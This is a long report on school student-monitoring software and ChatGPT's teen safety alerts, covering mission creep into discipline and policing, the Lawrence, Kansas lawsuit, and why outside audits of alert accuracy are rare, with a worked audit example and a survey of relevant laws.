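OpenAI disputed the findings. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because it has to confirm the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending notifications within an hour after that. The identity check is sensible, since an alert sent to the wrong adult could be dangerous. The delay may explain some of the missing alerts on new accounts, but Fowler says the testers also saw failures well after it should have ended.

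The age estimates did no better. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. Adults have also complained of being treated as teenagers, so the system seems to make both kinds of error, even though OpenAI promised to choose the teenage version when in doubt.

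These tests can show misses but not false alarms, because the testers were all pretending to be teenagers in danger. Waiting for a pattern over several weeks would probably prevent many false alarms about song lyrics, jokes and stories, but it would also miss a teenager who opens a new account and describes a plan on the first night. School monitoring companies mostly do the opposite and raise alerts over a single sentence, although they would describe their priorities in much the same words as Altman.

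### A bad objective or a failure to meet it

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, distinguish a badly chosen objective from a system that fails to meet its objective. They call the problem of choosing the right objective outer alignment. A system can fail to meet a good objective through ordinary error or through a failure of inner alignment, in which training gives it a different aim from the one its designers specified.

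In the case of the photography class in Lawrence, Kansas, the software and reviewers apparently mistook pictures of shoulders for sexual images of children. Detecting such images is a good objective, and better detection would have helped. In Durham, an alert about self-harm that may have been correct outed a student to an unsupportive family. The objective there had left out part of what protecting the student required.

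A model trained on labels from Gaggle's reviewers can fail in two ways. It can disagree with the reviewers, which more data may fix. But even a model that always agreed with them would copy their mistakes, including any reluctance to treat a possible case of trafficking as serious.

The missing alerts at OpenAI are harder to classify. The system failed by the standard of Altman's statement. But if OpenAI deliberately required weeks of worrying conversations to spare families false alarms, the software may have worked as designed, and the company would need to change the rule rather than improve the model.

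The rule was the problem in Logsdon-Wallace's case, because he had written about his suicide attempt for a teacher who would read it anyway. A better rule might have been to ask that teacher before alerting anyone else, unless the text suggested immediate danger.

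## How monitoring spreads to new purposes

Mission creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes, people or data beyond those that someone agreed to. A school can choose its categories and thresholds carefully and still, a few years later, be using the software for something nobody approved. Scholars often call this function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. On this definition, the system must change in kind, through steps so small that people notice the change only afterwards. Koops adds that the term is pejorative, and that people who use it are calling for a debate about the change.

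When a new use of monitoring is approved openly, parents can challenge it, even if it is a bad one. Suppose a school board wants its suicide prevention software to look for drug dealing as well. If the board announces the plan, hears from parents and votes, parents know who is responsible for the change and can push to repeal it. If an IT administrator just ticks a box marked "drugs", the software watches students in the same way, but parents don't learn of the change until a child gets into trouble.

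Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that the term "creep" makes new uses sound accidental, when companies build such systems to be repurposed. That is a good reason for a school to expect new uses when it signs a contract. But the term is still useful, because a school can compare what it approved with what the software now does, however flexible the product is.

### From pornography to suicide

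GoGuardian's first products kept students away from online pornography. According to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health*, a student then died by suicide at a school that was testing the software, and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented it. GoGuardian responded with a system that looked for signs of self-harm. At first it matched keywords and raised thousands of useless alerts, so the company trained a model with help from mental health experts. That cut the alerts to about 2,000 a week across five million students.

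The administrator's question was natural, and GoGuardian later sold its suicide alerts as a separate product, Beacon. Schools that bought Beacon chose to add the alerts, but the change was easier to miss at schools that already had the filter, because the company offered them the free version. An administrator could probably accept it without a board vote, since there was no purchase to approve. The software that had blocked pages would then also report children.

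Smaller changes followed. Alerts used to include browsing history from five minutes before and after the event. They now include 15 minutes on either side, so staff see half an hour of a child's browsing instead of ten minutes. Few school boards have probably voted on that change. Beacon also covers threats and violence. In 2025, its Active Planning category alone produced about 2,300 alerts a week, more than the whole system produced when Axios described it, although the number of students monitored may also have grown.

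### Evenings, weekends and students' own phones

Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied, 12 report monitoring students around the clock, wherever they are. That covers about seven times as many hours as a school year of 180 seven-hour days. Five companies (Blocksi, Gaggle, Navigate360, Netsweeper and Securly) claim to cover at least some activity on computers and phones that students own, and six claim to cover at least some activity on personal accounts.

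Not every school uses all the features that monitoring companies offer. In CDT's 2022 survey, 47 percent of teachers at schools that use monitoring said it continued outside school hours, and 45 percent said it didn't.

| Very or somewhat comfortable with monitoring | During school hours | All the time |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, on school devices | 77% | 53% |
| Parents, on personal devices | 70% | 42% |
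| Students, on school devices | 71% | 30% |
| Students, on personal devices | 54% | 29% |

Monitoring at night can serve the original purpose, since a student may well write a suicide note then, as one in Minneapolis did. But it also extends the school's authority into the home, where parents usually decide how much privacy a child has. Schools are also less able to respond at night. In the same survey, 77 percent of teachers thought their school handled alerts effectively during school hours, compared with 60 percent after hours.

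### More people receive the information

Monitoring outside school hours also sends alerts to new recipients, because someone has to answer an alert that arrives at two in the morning. CDT's 37 percent figure for after-hours alerts to the police covers any outside body concerned with public safety, and the survey question gave immigration enforcement as another example. Only 16 percent of the same teachers said a health or social services agency followed up on the alerts.

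A police officer who receives a suicide alert has duties besides preventing suicide. LA School Report describes warnings from civil rights groups that police in states with anti-abortion laws could use monitoring data to identify young people seeking reproductive health care. This is a fear rather than a documented case, but a school that sends alerts to the police has little control over what officers do with them.

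Student data other than safety alerts already seems to reach agencies with very different aims. In 2025, almost one in five teachers told the Center for Democracy & Technology that immigration enforcement received student data such as grades, attendance and discipline records. Some of these teachers may have been repeating what they had heard from colleagues.

### From safety to discipline

Punishment is probably the most common new use. In 2022, 78 percent of teachers at monitored schools told the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) that the software had flagged students for breaking disciplinary rules. Only 54 percent said the school had used it to refer students to a counsellor, therapist or social worker.

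The comparison doesn't show that schools punish more students than they help. The software raises flags automatically, but an adult has to make a referral. Both percentages also count teachers who knew of a case, not students. Some of the flags may have come from live screen viewing during lessons.

Seventy percent of teachers surveyed said their school used monitoring to find breaches of discipline, 47 percent to identify mental health crises and 45 percent to identify students who might endanger others. Some schools also used it to check whether students were staying on task.

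Some of these schools may have intended to use monitoring for discipline from the start. If so, their own purpose never changed, but they went beyond the purpose that families had accepted. In the same survey, 79 percent of parents were comfortable with monitoring to detect threats to others and 73 percent with its use to detect a mental health crisis. But 59 percent agreed that it could harm students in the long term if schools used it for discipline or took the data out of context.

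Parents can sign a form for a school device without knowing what monitoring they have agreed to. Almost all teachers said that families had to sign such a form, but only 65 percent of those teachers said it explained how the school would track students online. Fewer than half of the parents and students who had signed remembered such an explanation. A parent who thought the monitoring was for suicide prevention may not learn that it is also used for discipline until their child gets a detention.

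### Social Sentinel and campus protests

Social Sentinel sold colleges and schools a service that scanned social media for posts by students who might harm themselves or others. *Tracked* (2022), a Dallas Morning News investigation based on thousands of pages of records, describes how some campus police used the service to follow protests. The investigation identified 37 colleges that had used it since 2015, so most of the students in the documented cases were young adults rather than children. But at least 52 Texas school districts had also bought it.

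Police at Kennesaw State University in Georgia used Social Sentinel to monitor at least three protests in 2017. Before a town hall meeting with a US senator, an analyst entered information about demonstrators and protest groups and set up searches for posts about the event. A police briefing on the meeting identified a 19-year-old activist from a different college. That year, the university's job description for an intelligence analyst included monitoring Social Sentinel for "crime, civil unrest, protests".

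In 2018, police at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used a custom keyword list in the monitoring service Social Sentinel to find posts about protests against a Confederate statue. The university paid $24,500 a year for the service, and the records it gave reporters show no other use.

A cheerleader at North Carolina A&T said that her coaches mishandled her rape complaint, and protests followed. A Social Sentinel employee suggested keywords related to the protests, and the university's social media manager replied, "Yes, please add these in." The university denies monitoring the protests and says the company was trying to sell it an upgrade, but the reporters found no evidence that the custom list cost extra.

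The company also sought access to more private data. It began by scanning public posts, but by 2019 it was offering to scan students' university email. Its proposed contract with UNC-Charlotte said that email scanning was only for schools, yet an employee told the university that the company could add it. UNC-Charlotte didn't sign, citing its budget.

Navigate360, which bought Social Sentinel in 2020, called much of the investigation inaccurate, speculative or outdated. Its chief executive, J.P. Guilbault, said the service can't monitor protests and that the word "protest" isn't in its engines. That may be true of automatic detection, but it doesn't explain the records from Kennesaw State and Chapel Hill, where people entered their own search terms.

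The company itself may never have changed its purpose. Its co-founder Gary Margolis, a former campus police chief, traced the idea to a briefing in which a sergeant reported thefts, a sexual assault and a planned protest, all learned about online. By 2015 or 2016, the company was sending colleges a paper on using social media to gather intelligence about demonstrations, so monitoring protests seems to have been part of the plan from early on. It was still mission creep for any college that had bought the service only to prevent suicides and shootings.

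The service also seems to have done its advertised job poorly. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), an account by one of the investigation's reporters, says the team found no evidence that an alert had saved a student's life. Some officials estimated a "false positive rate" close to 99 percent, probably meaning that 99 percent of alerts were wrong. Campus police may be more tempted to find another use for a tool if it rarely detects what they bought it to detect.

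### Pasco County's list of children

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used information about children for policing, drawing mostly on official records rather than monitoring software. The school district's Early Warning System tracks grades, attendance and behaviour to find students at risk of failing. In 2020, the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office combined this data with state child welfare records and its own files to list 420 children who could "fall into a life of crime".

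The office scored children in 16 categories and gave them one of four labels in each, from "on track" to "critical". A child was labelled "at risk" for a single D grade, three absences in a quarter, being a victim of abuse or having a parent in prison. The schools involved had more than 30,000 students, so the list contained at most 1.4 percent of them. Far more students than that must have had a D or missed three days, so the office presumably required several bad labels before it listed a child. Even so, David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the office's manual cites, said that the vast majority of children such a method picks out would never get into serious trouble.

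The sheriff's office said that it used the list only to offer students mentoring and other help, and that the list also covered risks such as self-harm and becoming a victim of crime. But its 82-page manual mentioned none of those risks and referred in five places to finding likely criminals. The manual also encouraged deputies stationed in schools to use their relationships with students to find "the seeds of criminal activity".

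The sheriff's office didn't tell the children or their parents. The schools superintendent, Kurt Browning, didn't know about this use of the data either, and wasn't concerned when he learned of it. He said the agreement let the sheriff use the data only for official law enforcement purposes, and added, "I have to assume that's exactly what they are using it for."

Other parts of the contract were more restrictive. According to Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program*, the contract asked deputies to identify students "in need of services". The analysis concludes that the sheriff's office broke both the contract and FERPA, the federal law on school records. A deputy who works in a school may see records needed for that job, but generally can't share them with the rest of the office without a parent's consent. FERPA makes an exception for emergencies,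 but that exception can't plausibly cover continuous access to thousands of students' records.

#### The legal outcome

In May 2021, while the US Department of Education was investigating, the school board and the sheriff revised their agreement. Pasco County Schools' *Pasco Schools and Sheriff's Office Update Agreement Regarding Information Sharing is Approved* (2021) says deputies in schools lost access to grades, attendance, discipline records and the Early Warning System. One analyst at the sheriff's office kept access for the district's threat assessment team. The sheriff's crime centre kept access to everything but grades for threats and emergencies, and its staff now had to record what they looked at and why. Sheriff Chris Nocco said the office had never used grades, attendance or discipline to label a child a future criminal, which is hard to reconcile with the manual.

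The main lawsuit concerned a related programme in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on a separate list of "prolific offenders", some of them teenagers. Robert Jones, whose son was on the list, said deputies came hundreds of times in a year, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. Jones said they had listed his son after a fight that forced him to change schools.

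Jones and three others settled with the sheriff in December 2024 for $105,000. In *Case Closed*, written for the law firm that represented the four, Wilson (2024) calls the settlement an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. The sheriff's office told FOX 13 that settling was "strictly a financial decision" and that a court had found its written policies constitutional.

The Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) partly supports each side. It states that deputies' visits went beyond what the law allows at an innocent person's door and interfered with family relationships, but also that the sheriff denies liability. Its most valuable term is the sheriff's promise never to return to a similar programme of repeated visits without suspicion, and a federal court can enforce that promise. The agreement doesn't mention the list of schoolchildren.

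A Justice Department investigation of the school district eventually shifted to discrimination against students with disabilities, according to Disability Scoop's *Justice Department* (2024), and the resulting settlement doesn't directly address the sheriff's programme. Southern Legal Counsel reports that a Florida appeal court found the sheriff's office had unlawfully refused to release records about the programme, even though the request asked only for data that didn't identify anyone.

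### Why monitoring spreads

Monitoring spreads partly because data collected for one purpose takes little extra work to use for another. Pasco County is a good example. The sheriff's manual notes that most police departments can't find out which children come from "broken homes" and continues, "Fortunately, these records are available to us." At Kennesaw State, monitoring a protest took only an analyst and some search terms. GoGuardian's history fits this explanation less well, because its simple first attempt at suicide detection produced so many useless alerts that the company had to build a better system.

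Liability can also push schools to act on whatever the software finds. A principal who has seen a threat, or even a drawing of a gun, may be blamed for ignoring it. This probably helps explain the spread into discipline, and perhaps the administrator's question to GoGuardian. But liability doesn't explain why colleges monitored posts about a Confederate statue, since no college risked a lawsuit by failing to read them. In Pasco County, the sheriff defended data sharing by citing the law Florida passed after the 2018 Parkland school shooting. That law may explain why some access survived in 2021, but it doesn't explain why the list began, because the office had been identifying at-risk children since at least 2011.

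Vendors compete by adding features, as Social Sentinel did with its custom lists and email scanning. O'Daffer and colleagues say it is unclear how far companies persuade schools to adopt new kinds of monitoring and how far they supply what schools already want. Both happened in these cases. A Social Sentinel employee proposed the keywords at North Carolina A&T, while a GoGuardian customer raised the question of suicide first. Mission creep can also happen without a vendor, as in Pasco County, where the sheriff's office designed the list itself.

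The explanation that best fits all the cases is that new uses did not need fresh approval. None of the colleges that answered The Dallas Morning News had rules specifically for Social Sentinel, and the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, could change its monitoring company without announcing it. In Pasco County, a contract and a federal law did limit how the sheriff could use school records, but nobody at the district checked whether the sheriff was complying.

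The two worst cases also both involved systems operated by police. Campus police already deal with protests, and a sheriff's office already looks for offenders, so the new use would have seemed to them like part of their normal work. A counsellor with the same tools would have had much less reason to use them that way.

### What has limited it

A purpose limit restricts data to the uses it was collected for. European data protection law includes one, but Kornweitz points out that it isn't always clear which new purposes are incompatible with the original one, and that police can often override the limit on security grounds. The limits in the American cases had similar weaknesses. In 2015, Social Sentinel suggested that the University of North Texas adopt a rule against monitoring protests unless they threatened public safety. The reporters found no signed copy, and a police department could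 have stretched the exception to cover almost any large demonstration.

Koops recommends regularly reviewing what a system does and requiring its operators to justify any change. A reviewer who doesn't work for the sheriff could check Pasco County's new access records.

Taking away access has worked better than rules about use. After 2021, a deputy in a Pasco County school could no longer look up a student's grades in the district's system for any purpose. In 2016, Twitter, Facebook and Instagram cut off or limited access for Geofeedia, a service that police had used to monitor Black Lives Matter protesters. Geofeedia laid off more than half its staff within about a month. But UNC-Chapel Hill, whose police had asked a state agency to follow abortion protests, then looked for another service and signed with Social Sentinel. It ended that contract only after The Dallas Morning News published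 its investigation.

Deletion dates would limit what a new user could find in old records. When Pasco County revised its agreement, the sheriff had about 20 years of student records. The PASCO Coalition (2021), a group of civil rights and community organisations, demanded that officials erase the lists drawn from them. Southern Poverty Law Center's *PASCO Coalition Responds to Revised Agreement* criticises the sheriff and the district for not saying what would happen to the records. Deletion wouldn't have helped at Kennesaw State, where police were reading posts as people wrote them.

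Safety alerts are hard to separate from discipline because a threat of violence is both a danger and a breach of the rules. A school could still promise not to punish students for swearing, sexual content or anything else it learns of only through a suicide alert. Sending those alerts only to counsellors would make the promise easier to keep. CDT's figures suggest that many schools would have to change their practice considerably, and there is no good evidence yet on whether schools keep such a promise once an administrator has read the alert.

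Regular votes can end a programme, but only if people know about them. Pasco County's revised agreement was due to expire at the end of that school year, so the board would soon have to reconsider it. But the May 2021 vote wasn't on the meeting's agenda, and the public had no chance to comment. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, heard from the public before it voted to drop Gaggle.

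## Why outsiders can rarely check these systems

A school board deciding whether to renew its monitoring software would want to know how many students in danger the software finds and how many it misses. *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021) reports a warning that year from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that no independent research had shown that these systems could accurately identify students at risk of suicide or self-harm. Five years later, that is still largely true, although journalists, researchers and students have tried to find out whether they can.

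### Four obstacles

Misses are the hardest errors to count because nobody follows up on students the software didn't flag. A district may hear about a missed student only after a death or serious injury, and deaths are too rare in a single district to estimate how often the software misses students. If a student survives a suicide attempt and tells only a doctor, the evidence stays in medical records the school normally can't see.

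Acting on an alert also changes the outcome that would have shown whether the alert was right. Suppose a counsellor meets a student who has written about a suicide plan, and six months later the student is well. The alert may have been false, or it may have saved the student's life. Hospital researchers can test a model on old records because nobody acted on its predictions at the time, but a school buys monitoring software to act on alerts at once. A school could not leave urgent alerts unanswered as an experiment, but it could have a counsellor follow up a random half of the weak flags it currently ignores.

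The vendors keep their models and error rates private. O'Daffer and colleagues contacted one company, Sergeant Laboratories, several times, but it declined to explain its service. Vendors have fair reasons to hide their keyword lists, since students could avoid the words and competitors could copy them, but publishing an error rate would carry neither risk. Published tests would also go out of date quickly, given how often Gaggle has replaced its models.

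The evidence is children's private writing. An outsider has to read the sentences around "kill me" to judge whether it is a joke, so a proper check means another stranger reads what a student wrote for a friend or for themselves. Removing the student's name may not hide who wrote it, because classmates could easily recognise an essay about a parent's arrest or a brother's death.

### The lawsuit in Lawrence

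In August 2025, nine current and former high school students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in federal court. They argue that Gaggle searched their files without suspicion of wrongdoing, in breach of the Fourth Amendment, and interfered with student journalism that the First Amendment protects. According to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026), administrators agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from the software, but the students say the district never honoured the exemption.

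That October, Superintendent Jeanice Swift told the court that the district had stopped using Gaggle. The filing didn't mention that the district had replaced it with ManagedMethods, which also scans students' documents and email in Google's services. The Lawrence Journal-World reported the switch within days. The school board never voted on the new contract because it cost $14,700 for the school year, and only purchases above $20,000 need board approval. The board's president, GR Gordon-Ross, said administrators had kept members informed.

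The district says the change saves about $38,700 a year, which is a believable reason for it. But price is a poor way to decide which decisions need a public vote, because the cheaper product can scan the same email.

The switch also outdated what little the public knew about accuracy. Lawrence officials had judged almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts to be nonissues, but that figure can't be applied to ManagedMethods. O'Daffer and colleagues list ManagedMethods among the companies without human reviewers. They were wrong about Gaggle, but if they are right about ManagedMethods, the district's own staff now have to sort all the alerts.

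#### The request for records

On October 30, 2025, two student journalists asked the district for contracts, invoices, policies and internal messages about the switch. The Kansas Open Records Act gives an agency three business days to hand over records, explain a delay in detail, or refuse and cite the law that allows the refusal. According to a timeline in The Budget (2026), one student's newspaper, the district acknowledged the request but sent nothing more for three months. In January, the district quoted a fee of $12,815, which included lawyers' time at $200 an hour.

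Professional journalists fared little better. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* describes the newspaper's request, which also led to a three-month wait and a quote of nearly $13,000. When the newspaper greatly narrowed its request, the price fell to nearly $1,500.

On April 8, 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had broken the records law. The district had argued that the students were using their records request to get around a pause in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its evidence. Vratil found that no pause was in effect when the students made the request.

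She also ruled that the change of software didn't end the case, because the district had otherwise "not ceased or altered" what the students were challenging. If she had ruled the other way, a district could escape a lawsuit like this one by changing suppliers.

The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that Vratil also ruled for the district on some points. She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants, and dismissed claims from students who had graduated because the district no longer monitors them. This makes it hard for students to challenge monitoring in court, since plaintiffs can graduate and lose their claims in a case that takes 17 months to reach trial.

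Vratil gave the district until April 13 to answer the request properly. Eleven minutes before the deadline, the district's lawyers wrote that they had found nearly 27,000 items that might be relevant. The first 1,800 or so documents arrived the next evening. The district had marked them confidential, though no court order made them so, and had accidentally left some students' email addresses in them.

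At a hearing on April 23, Swift said the district had delayed because of student privacy, the size of the request and uncertainty about the lawsuit. Those concerns are reasonable, and 27,000 items is a lot for a school district to review. But the students had asked about a purchase, not for anyone's private writing, and the law lets an agency black out sensitive passages or object that a request is too burdensome.

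In June, Vratil found that the district hadn't acted in good faith. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. This is a serious finding in Kansas, where an appeal court held in *Clark v. U.S.D. No. 287* that "not in good faith" means dishonesty of belief, purpose or motive, so a late reply alone wouldn't qualify.

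The following month, she ordered the district to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. That was almost nine times what the district had wanted to charge for the records. But under *Clark*, people can't recover damages when an agency breaks the records law, so a student without a lawyer would have received no compensation for the delay.

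#### What the trial will decide

Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* reports that the district denies violating anyone's constitutional rights. The district argues that CIPA, the federal law on school internet safety, permitted the monitoring and perhaps required it, and that students can't reasonably expect privacy on platforms the school owns. It says the software only flagged and temporarily quarantined files, and that some of what it flagged, such as threats, isn't protected speech. It also argues that students could have used Microsoft 365, which the district provides without monitoring by either product.

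The argument about ownership is serious because whoever provides an account usually has some right to inspect it. The Microsoft argument may help the district on free speech, but it weakens the case for the software. If CIPA required this kind of monitoring, the district would presumably have to monitor the Microsoft accounts too. A student could also hide a suicide plan by writing it in Word instead of Google Docs.

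A jury trial is scheduled to start on January 4, 2027. It should settle whether the monitoring was lawful, but the jury won't have to decide how often the alerts were right.

### The documents released in Vancouver

The school district in Vancouver, Washington, exposed almost 3,500 unredacted student documents while answering a records request, The Hechinger Report says. Reporters from The Seattle Times and The Associated Press had asked what kind of content set off Gaggle's alerts. The district replied with links to Gaggle's saved screenshots, not realising that the reporters could open them. Students had written about addiction, eating disorders and heartbreak, and a few had revealed their sexuality or gender identity. The district apologised.

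Much of what the public knows about the text behind real alerts comes from this mistake. A table of alert counts would have shown how many documents Gaggle flagged for suicide or violence, but not that the false alarms included an essay about consent. But the students never agreed to let reporters read their writing. Dacia Foster, whose daughter wrote the short story that Gaggle flagged, would be upset if her daughter's private information got out, but she also wants to avoid a school shooting or a suicide. "What do I do?" she asked. "Pull my kid out of school?"

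Transparency and privacy conflicted in Vancouver, but they conflict much less over records like those the Lawrence students wanted. A contract or an invoice contains no student's writing, and staff can black out the names in an internal email. But an outsider can't judge the alerts themselves without reading them. A district could let a clinician read a random sample on its own computers and publish only the totals. That would have given the public a better estimate of Vancouver's false alarms than the leak did, without exposing any student to the press.

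### What outside checks have found

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has done one of the largest outside checks of a monitoring company's flags. For *GoGuardian: A Red Flag Machine By Design*, it sent records requests to 27 school districts in 2022 and 2023. Fewer than a third supplied the requested data. GoGuardian then told EFF that it had revised its keyword list, so EFF asked eight of the districts for newer records. Only three sent complete records, and two others said they had stopped using the product.

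In Imperial, California, a district of about 4,400 students, GoGuardian flagged 9,387 website visits in six days. More than 1,000 were searches for video games that the school's filter didn't block, and 44 were visits to the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. EFF found no direct reference to suicide among the flagged visits, apart from the title of a rap song. Elsewhere, the software flagged a National Archives page showing the US Constitution because the page's hidden code contained the titles of books about Bloody Sunday and Nazi concentration camps.

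EFF could identify these mistakes without knowing anything about the students, because the web address usually shows whether a page is harmful, but outsiders can't check a flagged diary entry this way.

The study also mostly covers keyword flags for inappropriate websites, and has much less evidence on Beacon's suicide and violence alerts. One Florida district supplied a couple of dozen Beacon alerts, most of them for searches plainly about suicide. One mistaken alert was about a student who had looked up the crossword clue "Western necktie" on a site that suggested "noose". Beacon looks considerably more accurate than the keyword system in this small sample, but the alerts can't show what it missed.

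GoGuardian's new list left out terms such as "lesbian" and slang in other languages that had caused the software to flag restaurant menus. The company attributed the change to a regular review, so EFF's requests may have had nothing to do with it. EFF could at least test the result, and it found in the new data that the software still flagged an "Am I gay?" quiz, now for the words "sex" and "sexual".

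One district sent EFF what appeared to be its students' entire browsing history for its study and failed to black out all the email addresses. EFF reported the error and had the district redact the file again. EFF has not published the data, but it will consider requests from researchers and journalists who want to check its findings. The Lawrence and Vancouver districts also accidentally exposed students' information when they released records. Districts therefore have some reason to worry about answering such requests, although the districts themselves made these mistakes.

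#### A request for Lawrence's audits

In 2024, Budington, a technologist at EFF, asked the Lawrence district for any audit of Gaggle's effectiveness or bias. The district had none. As a check on effectiveness, it could offer only a summary of how many alerts Gaggle had sent. It also said it had no examples of bias, but nobody had looked for any, so this is little evidence that Gaggle is unbiased.

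The district forwarded the questions to Gaggle, which said it couldn't answer them fully because of concerns about its intellectual property. Instead, it cited a survey of educators in which 95 percent of Gaggle users said the product helped keep students safe. Users also reported that, over two years, their safety platforms had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students enrolled. At one suicide per 10,000 young people a year, 200 students would be expected to have 0.04 suicides in two years, so the reported number of prevented suicides was 25 times the number that would normally have occurred.

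#### Testing what the software does

Outsiders can do some checks without reading anyone's private writing. The Utah State Board of Education worked with Brigham Young University and Internet Safety Labs to examine the data that 100 educational apps sent over the internet between 2023 and 2025. Many of the apps collected and shared student data in ways that seemed to break their privacy promises, according to Malwarebytes' *Popular school apps may be sharing student data with advertisers* (2026).

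Researchers could test monitoring software in much the same way as ChatGPT's parental alerts were tested, by typing invented suicide notes, jokes and short stories into dummy accounts. That would show how the software handles particular kinds of text, but not how many students at risk it misses, since many of them never type anything as clear as the invented notes.

### How an audit would work

Suppose a district of 10,000 students hires independent clinicians to check its software. In one month, the software flags 100 students. The clinicians interview all of them and confirm that 35 are in danger, a precision of 35 percent. To look for missed cases, they also interview 500 students chosen at random from the 9,900 the software didn't flag, and find one in danger.

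One in 500 is 0.2 percent, which would mean about 20 missed students among the 9,900. The software's sensitivity is then:

35 ÷ (35 + 20) = 64 percent

This estimate depends on a single student. It would be 47 percent if the sample had included two students in danger, and 100 percent if it had included none.

Auditors calculate a 95 percent confidence interval to show how uncertain the result is. If they repeated the sampling many times, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value.

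| | Unflagged students in danger | Missed students | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest misses | 0.005% | 0.5 | 99% |
| Best estimate | 0.2% | 20 | 64% |
| Most misses | 1.1% | 110 | 24% |

The clinicians have already found one missed student, so the number missed can't be as low as half a student, and sensitivity can be at most 97 percent. The district still can't tell from 500 interviews whether its software finds nearly everyone in danger or only a quarter of them.

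If the clinicians instead interviewed 5,000 of the unflagged students and found ten in danger, the range would narrow to roughly 53 to 73 percent. At half an hour each, those interviews would take 2,500 hours, more than two counsellors spend with students in a school year. Ten similar districts could share the work by interviewing 500 students each. If they found ten students in danger in total, the combined range would be about 49 to 79 percent. But the districts would need the same software with the same settings, and the vendor could not change the model until they finished.

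#### Consent and the duty to help

The clinicians would normally need consent from parents and students, and a student who is hiding a plan has a strong reason to refuse. Suppose 200 of the 500 students in the sample refuse, and two of them are in danger. The clinicians would find one case in 300 interviews and estimate sensitivity at about 51 percent. If all 500 students had taken part, the clinicians would have found three cases and estimated sensitivity at 37 percent.

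Clinicians who find a student in danger have to help as well as record that the system missed the case, and the consent form has to explain beforehand whom they will tell. That gives a frightened student another reason to refuse or lie. An anonymous questionnaire might get franker answers, but nobody could then help a student who reported being in danger.

Helping the student wouldn't spoil the audit, because the clinicians record whether each student is in danger on the day of the interview. It would spoil a study that tracked who later came to harm. If the best estimate is right, about 19 other students are in similar danger and neither the software nor the clinicians have found them, so the district would have good reason to offer everyone an interview.

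An audit like this avoids two of the obstacles. The clinicians need only the list of flagged students, so the vendor can keep its model secret, and nobody has to read what the students wrote. If the clinicians also had the software's scores, they could concentrate on students just below the threshold and probably find more misses with fewer interviews. They would still need to interview some students with low scores, including those who never write about their feelings on a school account.

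### What the law requires

No American state appears to require vendors to publish how often their safety alerts are wrong. State laws mostly control who can have students' data and what they can do with it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (September 2026) announced that California had updated its privacy rules for educational technology and extended them to higher education.

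A Minnesota law that took effect in the 2022–23 school year bars schools and their technology providers from monitoring what students do on school-issued devices, including the websites they visit. CSG Midwest's *Minnesota has new privacy protections for students using school-issued tech devices* (2022) describes exceptions, such as responding to an imminent threat to life or safety. A school that uses that exception must tell the student or parents what it accessed and why within 72 hours of the threat ending, according to guidance from SWWC Technology Solutions.

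The emergency exception is hard to apply to software that has to scan everyone before it can detect a threat. The statute also allows monitoring that a school needs to take part in funding programmes such as E-Rate, so how much it forbids depends partly on what CIPA means by "monitoring", which is unresolved. The statute also refers to school-issued devices, while products such as Gaggle can scan a student's account without accessing the device.

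Minnesota parents may inspect a complete copy of any contract with a technology provider (Minnesota Legislature, 2022). Such a right would have made Lawrence's switch harder to hide, but a contract doesn't have to include an error rate.

A 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature came closer to describing an audit. As introduced, it defined software as "independently verified" if an impartial third party checks it for safety and effectiveness. The third party could not have a financial or contractual relationship with the vendor. This restriction protects the third party's independence, but it could rule out an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement to see the vendor's model.

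The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring makers of systems it classes as high-risk to test them, state their accuracy in the instructions and design them so that people can oversee them. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, grading, deciding what level of education a student should receive and detecting cheating in tests. It doesn't include scanning students' writing for signs of suicide or violence. A tool could still count as high-risk under another heading, for example if its maker intends the police to use it to assess who might commit a crime. The Act also bans most systems that infer students' emotions at school, but the Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data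 such as faces and voices, not from text.

Even if a school safety product counted as high-risk in education, its maker could assess the product's compliance itself, without an outside auditor. The maker would give the accuracy figure to the school using the product, and the Act wouldn't require the school to find out how many students the software had missed.
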